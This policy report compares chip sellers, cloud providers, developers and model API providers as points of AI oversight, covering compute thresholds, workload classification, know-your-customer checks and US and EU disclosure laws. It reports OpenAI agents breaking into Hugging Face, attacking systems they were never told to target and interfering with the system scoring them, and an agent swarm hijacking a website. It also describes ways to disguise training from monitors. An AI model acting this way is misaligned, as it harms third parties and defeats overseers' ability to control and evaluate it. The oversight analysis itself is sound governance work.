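# Chips, Cloud Providers, Developers and Model APIs Compared as Points of AI Oversight

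## The four layers and the criteria for comparing them

A government can regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at four layers of its supply chain: the firms that sell AI chips, the cloud providers that rent out computing power, the developers that build AI models, and the firms that sell access to finished models. A rule for chip sellers might forbid exports to a certain country. A rule for cloud providers might require them to check who their customers are. Developers might have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and a firm that sells access might have to cut off a customer who uses the model to write malware.

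A government can regulate all four layers at once. But the firms at each layer know different things about AI activity and have different ways to stop it, so a rule that works at one layer can be useless at another.

### One model's path through the layers

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the firms involved have said a lot about how they built it.

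The path starts with chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs but does not manufacture the processors on which most developers train large models. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for drawing computer graphics but also suit the arithmetic of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of near-monopolies. Nvidia holds over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share at about 90%, a figure for the whole market rather than for Astra's chips. This layer sells hardware, mostly to firms that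 fill data centers with it.

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* reported that Crusoe, a data-center builder, was developing the site, a campus in Abilene, with Oracle on land that Lancium owns. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* describes the site as running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, Oracle's computing rental business, though the passage concerns GPT-5.5, an earlier model trained there. Oracle is the cloud provider here, while owning the land or constructing the building does not let a firm see what the chips compute.

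A cloud provider sells time on chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, prefer the term "compute provider" (compute is shorthand for computing power) and define the business by the customer's freedom to decide what to run on the provider's hardware. Most developers rent because a large data center can cost several billion dollars, and even rich companies may wait months or years for a big order of chips.

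The developer is the firm that trains the model. Training a language model usually starts with a network of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The computer gives the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. When training stops, the weights contain whatever the model has learned. A finished model is a very large file of weights plus a comparatively small program for running them. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, so developers guard the file closely unless they choose to publish it as an open-weight model. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy might need only a few dozen.

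A developer can sell its model in several ways. OpenAI, for example, offers Astra to subscribers through ChatGPT and to other companies through an application programming interface (API), a channel for one program to send requests to another. The customer's software sends text, the model runs on the provider's chips, and the answer comes back. The weights never leave the provider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs seven cents.

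The seller at this last layer need not be the developer. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announces that Amazon's customers can call OpenAI's model through Amazon's own service. Amazon is therefore a cloud provider when it rents out bare chips and a model API provider when it sells access to Astra. Heim and colleagues make the same distinction. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, even when the same company also provides compute. Because one firm can occupy several layers, a layer is best understood as a kind of transaction.

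Chips and data centers are also needed after training. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a faster version of Astra, sold through the OpenAI API, that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Running a finished model, called inference, uses more computing power in total than training does. One answer to a customer takes far less than a training run, but there are a great many customers. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates by Nvidia (80% to 90%) and Amazon (90%) of inference's share of AI work. Those estimates are several years old and come from companies describing their own business, but both put inference well ahead of training.

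### Training compute and powers of ten

Many rules about AI depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An operation is something like adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The exponent, which is the small raised number or the number after the ^ sign, gives the number of zeros, so 10^3 is 1,000, 10^6 is a million, and 10^26 is a 1 with 26 zeros after it. Multiplying two powers of ten adds their exponents, so 10^5 times 10^15 is 10^20. Dividing one by another subtracts the second exponent from the first.

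This notation makes big differences look small. A model trained with 10^26 operations used ten times the compute of one trained with 10^25, and a thousand times the compute of one trained with 10^23. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models that they trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A legal trigger of this kind is called a compute threshold.

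Estimating training compute is a matter of multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose that a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and that a developer links 100,000 of them, which is 10^5. Together they perform 10^20 operations per second. The executive order used the same figure, 10^20, as one of its tests for a computing cluster large enough to report. Such a cluster would need 10^26 divided by 10^20, or 10^6 seconds, to reach the threshold for models. A million seconds is about eleven and a half days. (These are round numbers for illustration, not Astra's, and since no cluster runs at its rated peak all the time, the real run would take longer.)

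Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. At that pace, training compute grows tenfold in about twenty months. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when they wrote in February 2024, but a fixed threshold covers more models over time. They also warn that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms make models more capable with the same number of operations, and some narrow models can be dangerous without much compute.

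### Why computing power attracts regulators

The standard case for governing AI through computing power comes from a paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. They ask which of a model's ingredients (data, algorithms, compute and skilled people) a government could realistically control, and they choose compute because of four properties.

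Compute is detectable, meaning outsiders can find it. For example, Amazon announced a supercomputer of 20,000 Nvidia chips. Each unit of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A machine that size needs a large building, permits and a substantial power supply, and satellite images will usually reveal it. A dataset needs none of these things. However, an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which models run inside it.

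Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging it. While a chip runs one user's calculation, no one else can use it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable in the sense that a regulator can measure it. Chips come in whole numbers and have known specifications, such as operations per second and memory capacity. Talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for instance, favor older researchers and vary by field. Even with chips, though, people need to agree on a unit. Nvidia's chief executive wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "100K+" Nvidia chips in racks of 72. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that this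 would mean 7.2 million GPUs if the figure counts racks, or about 1,400 racks if it counts GPUs, and calls the second reading almost certainly right. Nvidia's product names add to the confusion, since one GB200 "chip" combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The remaining property is that the supply chain is concentrated. A rule that binds Nvidia, TSMC and ASML covers nearly all advanced AI chips, and a rival would struggle to replace these companies because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

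Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient and the resulting trained model on all four properties. Their ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
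| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Later papers have mostly accepted this account, with qualifications. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) repeats that governments can restrict access to compute, but notes that developers may come to use different types of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that policies invoking hardware controls tend to assume the controls are technically feasible without showing that they are. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that when a resource is easy to meter and deny, it serves corporate control as much as public oversight.

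### From ingredients to layers

The table compares compute with other ingredients of AI, not the four layers with one another. In the paper, "compute" covers both chips and the rented use of chips, which are two layers with different sellers. The column for trained models rates the models themselves and gives little information about the firms that train them or sell access to them. The table therefore doesn't show that chips or cloud services are better places for rules than developers or APIs. Comparing the layers takes a further step, because the same property can be rated differently at each one.

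Excludability, for example, belongs to whoever possesses the chip, according to Sastry and colleagues. Nvidia has the power to exclude until delivery, after which it normally passes to the data center's operator. Trained models get only a "medium" for excludability because people can copy weights, but an API customer never receives the weights, so the provider can easily refuse a request. On concentration, trained models score as high as compute in the table, so this property alone gives no reason to prefer chips to developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses "concentrated" mainly for the small number of companies that have the computing power to develop frontier AI, and mentions TSMC as further support. Those companies hold chips while TSMC makes them, so they belong to different layers.

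Five criteria allow a like-for-like comparison of the layers:

- Detectability is how far a firm at a given layer, or a regulator relying on that firm, can see the activity that matters. Seeing that chips exist is different from seeing what they are doing.
- Control over access has two parts. Excludability is whether the firm can refuse a customer to begin with, and revocability is whether it can withdraw access that it has already granted.
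- Timing separates ex ante oversight, which acts before a developer trains or releases a model, from ex post oversight, which acts afterwards.
- The number of firms is a count of how many companies a rule must bind in order to cover most of the relevant activity.
- Cross-border reach is how far one country's rules affect chips, firms and customers in other countries.

Quantifiability is not a separate criterion in this list because it mostly supports the others. For example, a compute threshold is useful only if someone at the layer in question can count operations.

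The four properties do not include timing or cross-border reach, although Sastry and colleagues discuss timing separately. They argue that rules on the use of finished models cannot be enough for the most severe risks, because copies of a model are hard to find once they spread and a single use can do harm far out of proportion to its scale. On cross-border reach, the UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that a developer can get around checks based on the location or shipment of chips by renting data-center capacity in another jurisdiction, without moving any chips.

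## What chip sellers and cloud providers can see

### What a sale reveals

A chip seller knows about as much as any wholesaler: who placed the order, which chips they bought and how many, and where they said the chips were going. It can see much less after delivery, because the buyer can resell the chips without telling the seller, and the seller can't see what anyone computes on them.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) compares chip exports with cloud services. At the time, US export controls restricted Chinese organizations' purchases of the most advanced AI chips, and some members of Congress wanted to stop those organizations from renting such chips too. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting. They argued that controls on physical chips have to be blunt because the United States can't take a chip back after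 export or control what its owner does with it. A few chips are little cause for concern, but an organization could combine many small purchases into one powerful cluster. If twenty firms each buy 1,000 chips and pass them to a single developer, the seller has a record of twenty modest orders, while the developer has 20,000 chips.

Many of a chip seller's customers are cloud providers. The order form names the cloud provider rather than the developers that will rent from it, so it doesn't show the seller who will use the chips, even when everyone is honest. In 2023 a Chinese company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, and the United States did not extend its chip controls to computing power rented from foreign data centers until November 2026.

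Most of the change since 2023 has been in research. In 2024 Heim and colleagues suggested a registry in which firms would report each sale and transfer of advanced chips to the government. That would expose resale if the resellers reported it. Other researchers want chips to prove where they are, which would also help with resale if it worked. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) write that researchers are still studying whether both ideas are feasible, and point out that neither would tell a regulator what the chips are doing. Nvidia's GPUs do measure their own power draw, temperature and activity, but whoever runs the machine controls the software that reads those measurements, so Nvidia does not get them merely by selling the chip.

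### What a cloud provider records

A cloud provider keeps its chips while customers use them, and it has commercial reasons to monitor them, such as billing accurately, keeping the machines working and catching fraud. Heim and colleagues sorted the data that providers hold into five categories, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them. In the table, a node is a single computer, which usually contains several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

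| Category | Examples | What it helps the provider work out | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Much of it, yes |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Whether the customer had enough computing power for a large training run | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between nodes | What kind of work is running, and how much | Partly, by changing the work, probably at a cost in performance |
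| Node readings | How busy each chip's processing cores and memory are | The same, in finer detail | Partly, by changing the work, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code and data | Training program, dataset, settings | Exactly what the customer is doing | The provider normally can't look |

Billing records are probably the most useful category. A customer can lie about its name, but it can't use 20,000 chips while the provider believes it has 200. The order alone is also evidence of the customer's plans, since someone who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network is much more likely to be planning a large training run than someone who asks for fifty.

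Cluster and node readings help distinguish kinds of work because each loads the machines differently. In a large training run, all the chips repeat the same cycle together for weeks. Heim and colleagues therefore expect fairly constant chip use, regular patterns of data exchange between nodes, and little internet traffic. Activity in a cluster that answers customers' requests rises and falls with demand. Counters on the chip can also record the precision of the numbers it processes, which is commonly lower in AI work than in scientific simulations.

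Power draw also differs between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports an earlier study of language models in cloud data centers, which measured how much extra equipment an operator could safely connect to the same power supply. The margin was about 3% for training, because the chips reach peak power at the same time, and about 21% for inference.

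Not every provider has all these readings. Some customers rent "bare metal", a whole machine without the provider's management software. Node readings are then hard to collect, although the provider still controls the network.

Customers' code and data are private by design, and cloud providers promise not to open them unless they must to keep the cluster working or to comply with the law. This limits which rules a provider can help to enforce. The lower threshold in Executive Order 14110, for example, depended on what the training data contained. A provider could estimate the number of operations, but it could not tell whether the data consisted of protein sequences or ordinary text. It also could not check whether a developer had run a required safety test.

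Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing as a possible way around this. Some modern processors contain a sealed area where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read it. The hardware can confirm particular facts about the program, such as which test the customer ran, while keeping everything else secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques for checking AI work in commercial data centers. They also need the customer's cooperation, so they are more useful for developers that want to prove their compliance than for those with something to hide.

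### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from technical records what kind of job is running. For oversight, the provider mainly wants to know whether a customer is training a model, adjusting an existing one, running a finished one, or doing something unrelated to AI. It can write simple rules by hand, such as "more than 10,000 chips, constantly busy, for over a month", or train a statistical program on many records whose job types are already known.

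Heim and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95% for this. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used records from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing center. Tang, Chen and colleagues prepared the records and describe them in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). They ran ten common families of neural networks, such as image recognizers and language models, on a cluster with two Nvidia V100 chips in each node, and labelled the 3,430 resulting jobs by hand. For each chip, they logged seven readings over time, including power draw, temperature and memory use.

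The task was to name the network from the readings. Tang and colleagues had tried this with one-minute slices of each job. Weiss and colleagues instead divided each job's full record into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the average or variability of each reading in each window. Their best programs named the right network for at least 95% of the records held back for testing, compared with a best result of 90% using slices.

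That is a good result, but a regulator would need a provider to tell training from inference, and to do so in time to stop a training run. Tang and colleagues describe the labelled jobs as AI training jobs, so the test did not involve telling training from inference. Weiss and colleagues also got their best scores from records of complete jobs, and they list earlier classification as future work. The 95% may also be too high. One job could use several chips, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided the records by chip rather than by job, so records from the same job could have been used both to train the classifier and to test it.

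Heim and colleagues give three more reasons for caution. The researchers generated most of the data by running the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than real customers'. They also used few types and sizes of hardware. And an error rate of 5% may be far too high if each error can mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

The last reason is stronger than it sounds, because reportable training runs are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider handles 10,000 jobs in a month and ten of them are reportable. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time will catch nine or ten of the reportable jobs but also flag about 500 others, so nearly every alarm will be false. Heim and colleagues recommend looking only at customers with enough chips to matter. If that leaves 200 jobs, the false alarms fall to about ten, and staff can ask the flagged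 customers what they are doing. The classifier therefore works best as a second filter after the billing records.

Tests in 2026 came closer to the regulator's problem. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether they could tell if a chip was training a model. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including the H100 and the newer B200, and recorded nine built-in readings every second. The jobs included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific calculations. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and it was nearly as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. The abstract gives the 98.2% for all the jobs, including disguised training, but the results section gives it for undisguised jobs, which is the safer reading. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs as training.

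Their results also bear on the complaint about uniform hardware. A classifier trained on one type of data-center chip was more than 90% accurate on another, but between consumer and data-center chips the accuracy often fell below 50%, worse than chance. A cloud provider can manage this problem by collecting examples on the chips it rents out. The effect of scale is harder to judge. No machine in the study had more than eight chips, whereas OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training jobs that used several chips, which is encouraging, but they didn't test a cluster thousands of times larger.

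Customers can also disguise training as other work. In the same study, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised jobs, but averaged 95.2% across outside disguises that were new to it. Training is difficult to hide because, unlike inference, it has to correct the model's weights after making a prediction. Calculating the corrections takes about twice as many operations as predicting, and those operations use electricity whatever the customer calls the job.

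In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. A developer racing competitors on a very expensive cluster might not accept that slowdown, but one determined to avoid the law might.

### Who takes the readings

Readings are trustworthy only if the party being checked can't alter them. A cloud provider can usually trust its readings of a tenant's activity, because the provider controls the machine's underlying software and the tenant doesn't. But when a government checks a cloud provider, or a developer that runs its own data center, the operator can invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job while running a different job. A better classifier doesn't help, because the data going into it are false.

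Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, without using any of the operator's software, and sampled the current ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded seventeen open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using only the current, their classifier distinguished training, inference and everything else with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. The moment when the chip updates the weights was especially easy to recognize.

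An inspector using a probe would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip. Other researchers are looking for ways to avoid putting a probe on every machine. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a whole data center's electricity use when one big training run operates alongside many smaller jobs, and compares it with the electricity use when inference replaces the big run. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) deals with the case in which an inspector can trust neither the computer nor the chip inside it. It uses delays in calculations and memory access as signs that a chip is busy, which is useful but does not show that the chip is training a model.

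All of this assumes that training and inference will keep looking different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that they may converge as developers use more computing power to run models and adapt them after the initial training. Heim and colleagues expect changes in algorithms and chips to alter the signature of a large training run, so providers would have to keep updating their classifiers.

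### Counting operations

A cloud provider may be able to tell that a customer is using a lot of compute without knowing what the customer is doing with it. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer's rented chips have performed. The simplest version uses billing records to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the time they were rented, then multiplies the result by utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Setting utilization to 100% gives an upper bound, and using a realistic figure gives an estimate.

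Suppose a customer rents 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second.

- At peak speed throughout, the customer could perform 25,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million operations, or about 1.9 × 10^26.
- At 35% utilization, the figure is about 0.7 × 10^26.

If the legal threshold is 10^26, the upper bound is above it but the estimate is below it. The customer would reach the threshold at a utilization of about 51%. Billing records don't show whether utilization was that high, so the provider has to check the machines.

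The peak speed is also debatable. Heim and colleagues calculated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 operations. That implies a peak of roughly 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second, well below the round number used here. At the lower speed, the customer in the example has an upper bound of 1.2 × 10^26 and an estimate of about 0.4 × 10^26, so it is still unclear whether the customer crossed the threshold. But for a customer with 20,000 chips, the upper bound would be above the threshold at the higher speed and just below it at the lower one. Chips also work faster on less precise numbers, so a rule needs to specify which peak speed to use.

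Heim and colleagues call the billing method theoretical, as opposed to empirical accounting, which uses measurements. Counters on a chip can record the instructions it has carried out, and the flow of data to and from its memory gives another estimate. Power draw can help where neither is available, but the provider must first calibrate it for that type of chip because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. A provider would do well to record operations per second as well as the total, since a customer might split one job among several companies.

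Even a perfect count gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. The customer might have trained five small models instead of a large one, or spent half the time serving users. Development also involves trial runs, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the compute of the final training run. That would put the final run in the example at about 0.2 to 0.35 × 10^26 operations. A provider could narrow this down by also classifying workloads to estimate how much of the total went to training.

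### Know-your-customer checks above a threshold

These measurements have little legal value if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. To prevent money laundering, banks already have to verify their customers' identities and find out who ultimately owns corporate customers. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks from compute providers. In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips.

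The checks would apply only above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, with government and industry reviewing the figure regularly. A customer approaching the threshold would have to provide its incorporation papers and identify its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control the company or own at least a quarter of it). The provider would check these details against government registries and ask what the compute was for. It would keep records, watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Possible warning signs include unexplained funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than the best current models need.

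Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could run the trigger without looking at code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. For the 25,000 rented H100s and a threshold of 10^26, the upper-bound method would give warnings after about 23 and 37 days, and the customer would reach the threshold on day 47. Assuming 35% utilization, the first warning would come on day 67 and the second would not come during the rental. An upper bound seems the better choice. Checking the identity of a large customer that turns out to be below the threshold is a small burden, but accusing one of an illegal training run on the same evidence would be reckless.

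Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier model needs or far more than the threshold. Orders above the threshold usually involve the provider's sales staff, so a rental worth tens of millions of dollars is unlikely to surprise the provider. Their scheme is narrower than the rules that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024, which would have required American providers to verify all foreign customers. Heim and colleagues noted complaints that such a broad rule would harm privacy and competitiveness without doing much about cyberattacks.

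Egan and Heim accept that a narrow scheme would miss smaller models that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. The scheme also depends on documents that malicious customers have strong reason to fake. Banks have struggled for years with shell companies, which exist mainly to hide their owners, and Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to produce convincing fake identity documents with neural networks. Asking customers about their purpose is even less reliable, since the provider can't read their code to check the answer and has to rely on the classification methods above.

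The history of bank reporting also suggests that enforcing a rule is harder than writing it. US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, but from 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the requirement and few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reports increased sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported.

Cloud companies, like banks, have a motive to be careless, because the customers they would have to question are among their largest. The motive is stronger when provider and developer are the same firm, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as Amazon and Anthropic do. Heim and colleagues warn that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly direct inspections. A company that trains models in its own data center has all the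 readings described here and no independent provider to check them, so a regulator would depend largely on what the company chose to disclose.

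## What developers and model API providers can see

### What only the developer knows

A cloud provider has to infer from power draw and billing records whether a customer is training a model, but the developer already knows. It chose the training data, counted the training operations, and has the results of every test, including tests of versions it never released. It also knows how its staff use a new model before anyone outside the company has access.

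Even so, a developer can miss what its own models are doing. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the agents attacking systems they had no instructions to target and trying to interfere with the system that was scoring them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from July 11 to 13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

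Even developers struggle to verify many properties of their models, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, because methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are still inadequate. A developer can tell a regulator how a model behaved in tests, but can't yet certify what the model will do by examining its weights.

### What the laws make developers disclose

Three US states now require developers to publish or report some of what they know. All three laws use the same compute threshold and put most duties only on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

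*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first and supplied much of the wording for the others. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

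A large developer has to do four things under SB 53:

- Publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects unreleased weights, and then follow that framework.
- Publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
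- Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The third duty covers internal risks that the second leaves out. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to someone else, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report. The state gets the summary of internal risks but keeps it confidential. The developer doesn't have to hand over training data or raw test results, and it can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

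New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act mostly follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident. It also requires them to tell a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services who owns them. That office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, which may be the more important difference.

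Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, goes further than the two earlier laws by requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Advocates had wanted audits in the earlier laws too, but those provisions were dropped (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). The governor signed the Illinois bill on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

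The European Union's AI Act requires more information about how a developer made its model. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including a description of training and testing, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, developers must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail and generally expects developers of these models to bring in independent evaluators.

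| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes | In a separate directive |

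### How far to trust a self-report

Self-reporting has advantages. The developer has the information and the people who understand it, so a regulator can start learning without first recruiting hundreds of specialists. Others can also hold a developer to its published framework. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations. Developers also sometimes publish embarrassing news. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that one of its models had hacked outside systems, after a similar disclosure in July involving three companies.

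As a contrary example, the same article cites a Reuters report that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and that OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The article also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a strong reason to avoid bad news.

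Google published a safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety document and told the news site TechCrunch that the model wasn't at the frontier. Both releases were legal. One of the California legislature's reasons for SB 53 was its finding that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public.

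But a mandatory report is only as broad as its definition. California recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

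Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. The hijacked German website probably falls outside it as well, unless the agents' conduct met the test for deception. New York and Illinois copied the definition. The EU's code of practice is broader because it treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself.

An employee could still tell a regulator about an unreported incident. California bars developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities about a serious danger or a legal violation, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel. The protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while preparing training data has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act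 has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Shortly before Illinois acted, the law firm Akerman argued that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for checking that a developer followed its own framework. The Illinois audit is meant to supply one. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor writes a report describing any material deviations from the law, and the developer publishes a redacted copy.

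The developer chooses and pays the auditor, may forbid it to take notes or remove documents, and sends the state only the redacted report. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and with a framework that the developer wrote, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily. The section of the act that auditors must check doesn't cover incident reporting. An auditor would look at the developer's procedures for identifying incidents but wouldn't necessarily look for an incident that the developer had failed to report.

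It is also unclear who will do the audits, which start in 2028. MultiState says this gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who comes once a year reads about decisions after the company has made them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised something closer to continuous observation, with outside evaluators working inside the company and having access like an employee's (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They would assess whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment (roughly, whether its behavior matches its developers' intentions) during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

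This is much broader access than Anthropic had offered before. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, already provided for an independent reviewer. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy called for one only if a model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted its own risk report.

Embedded evaluators could address the main weakness of self-reports, because they might find incidents that the company hadn't noticed or didn't want to mention. That depends on how independent they are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, and a plant can't remove an inspector it dislikes, but an AI company that voluntarily hosts evaluators can normally ask them to leave.

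State law may make the promise slightly more binding. If a developer writes embedded evaluators into its published framework, California can fine it for ignoring them. The developer could still amend the framework if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

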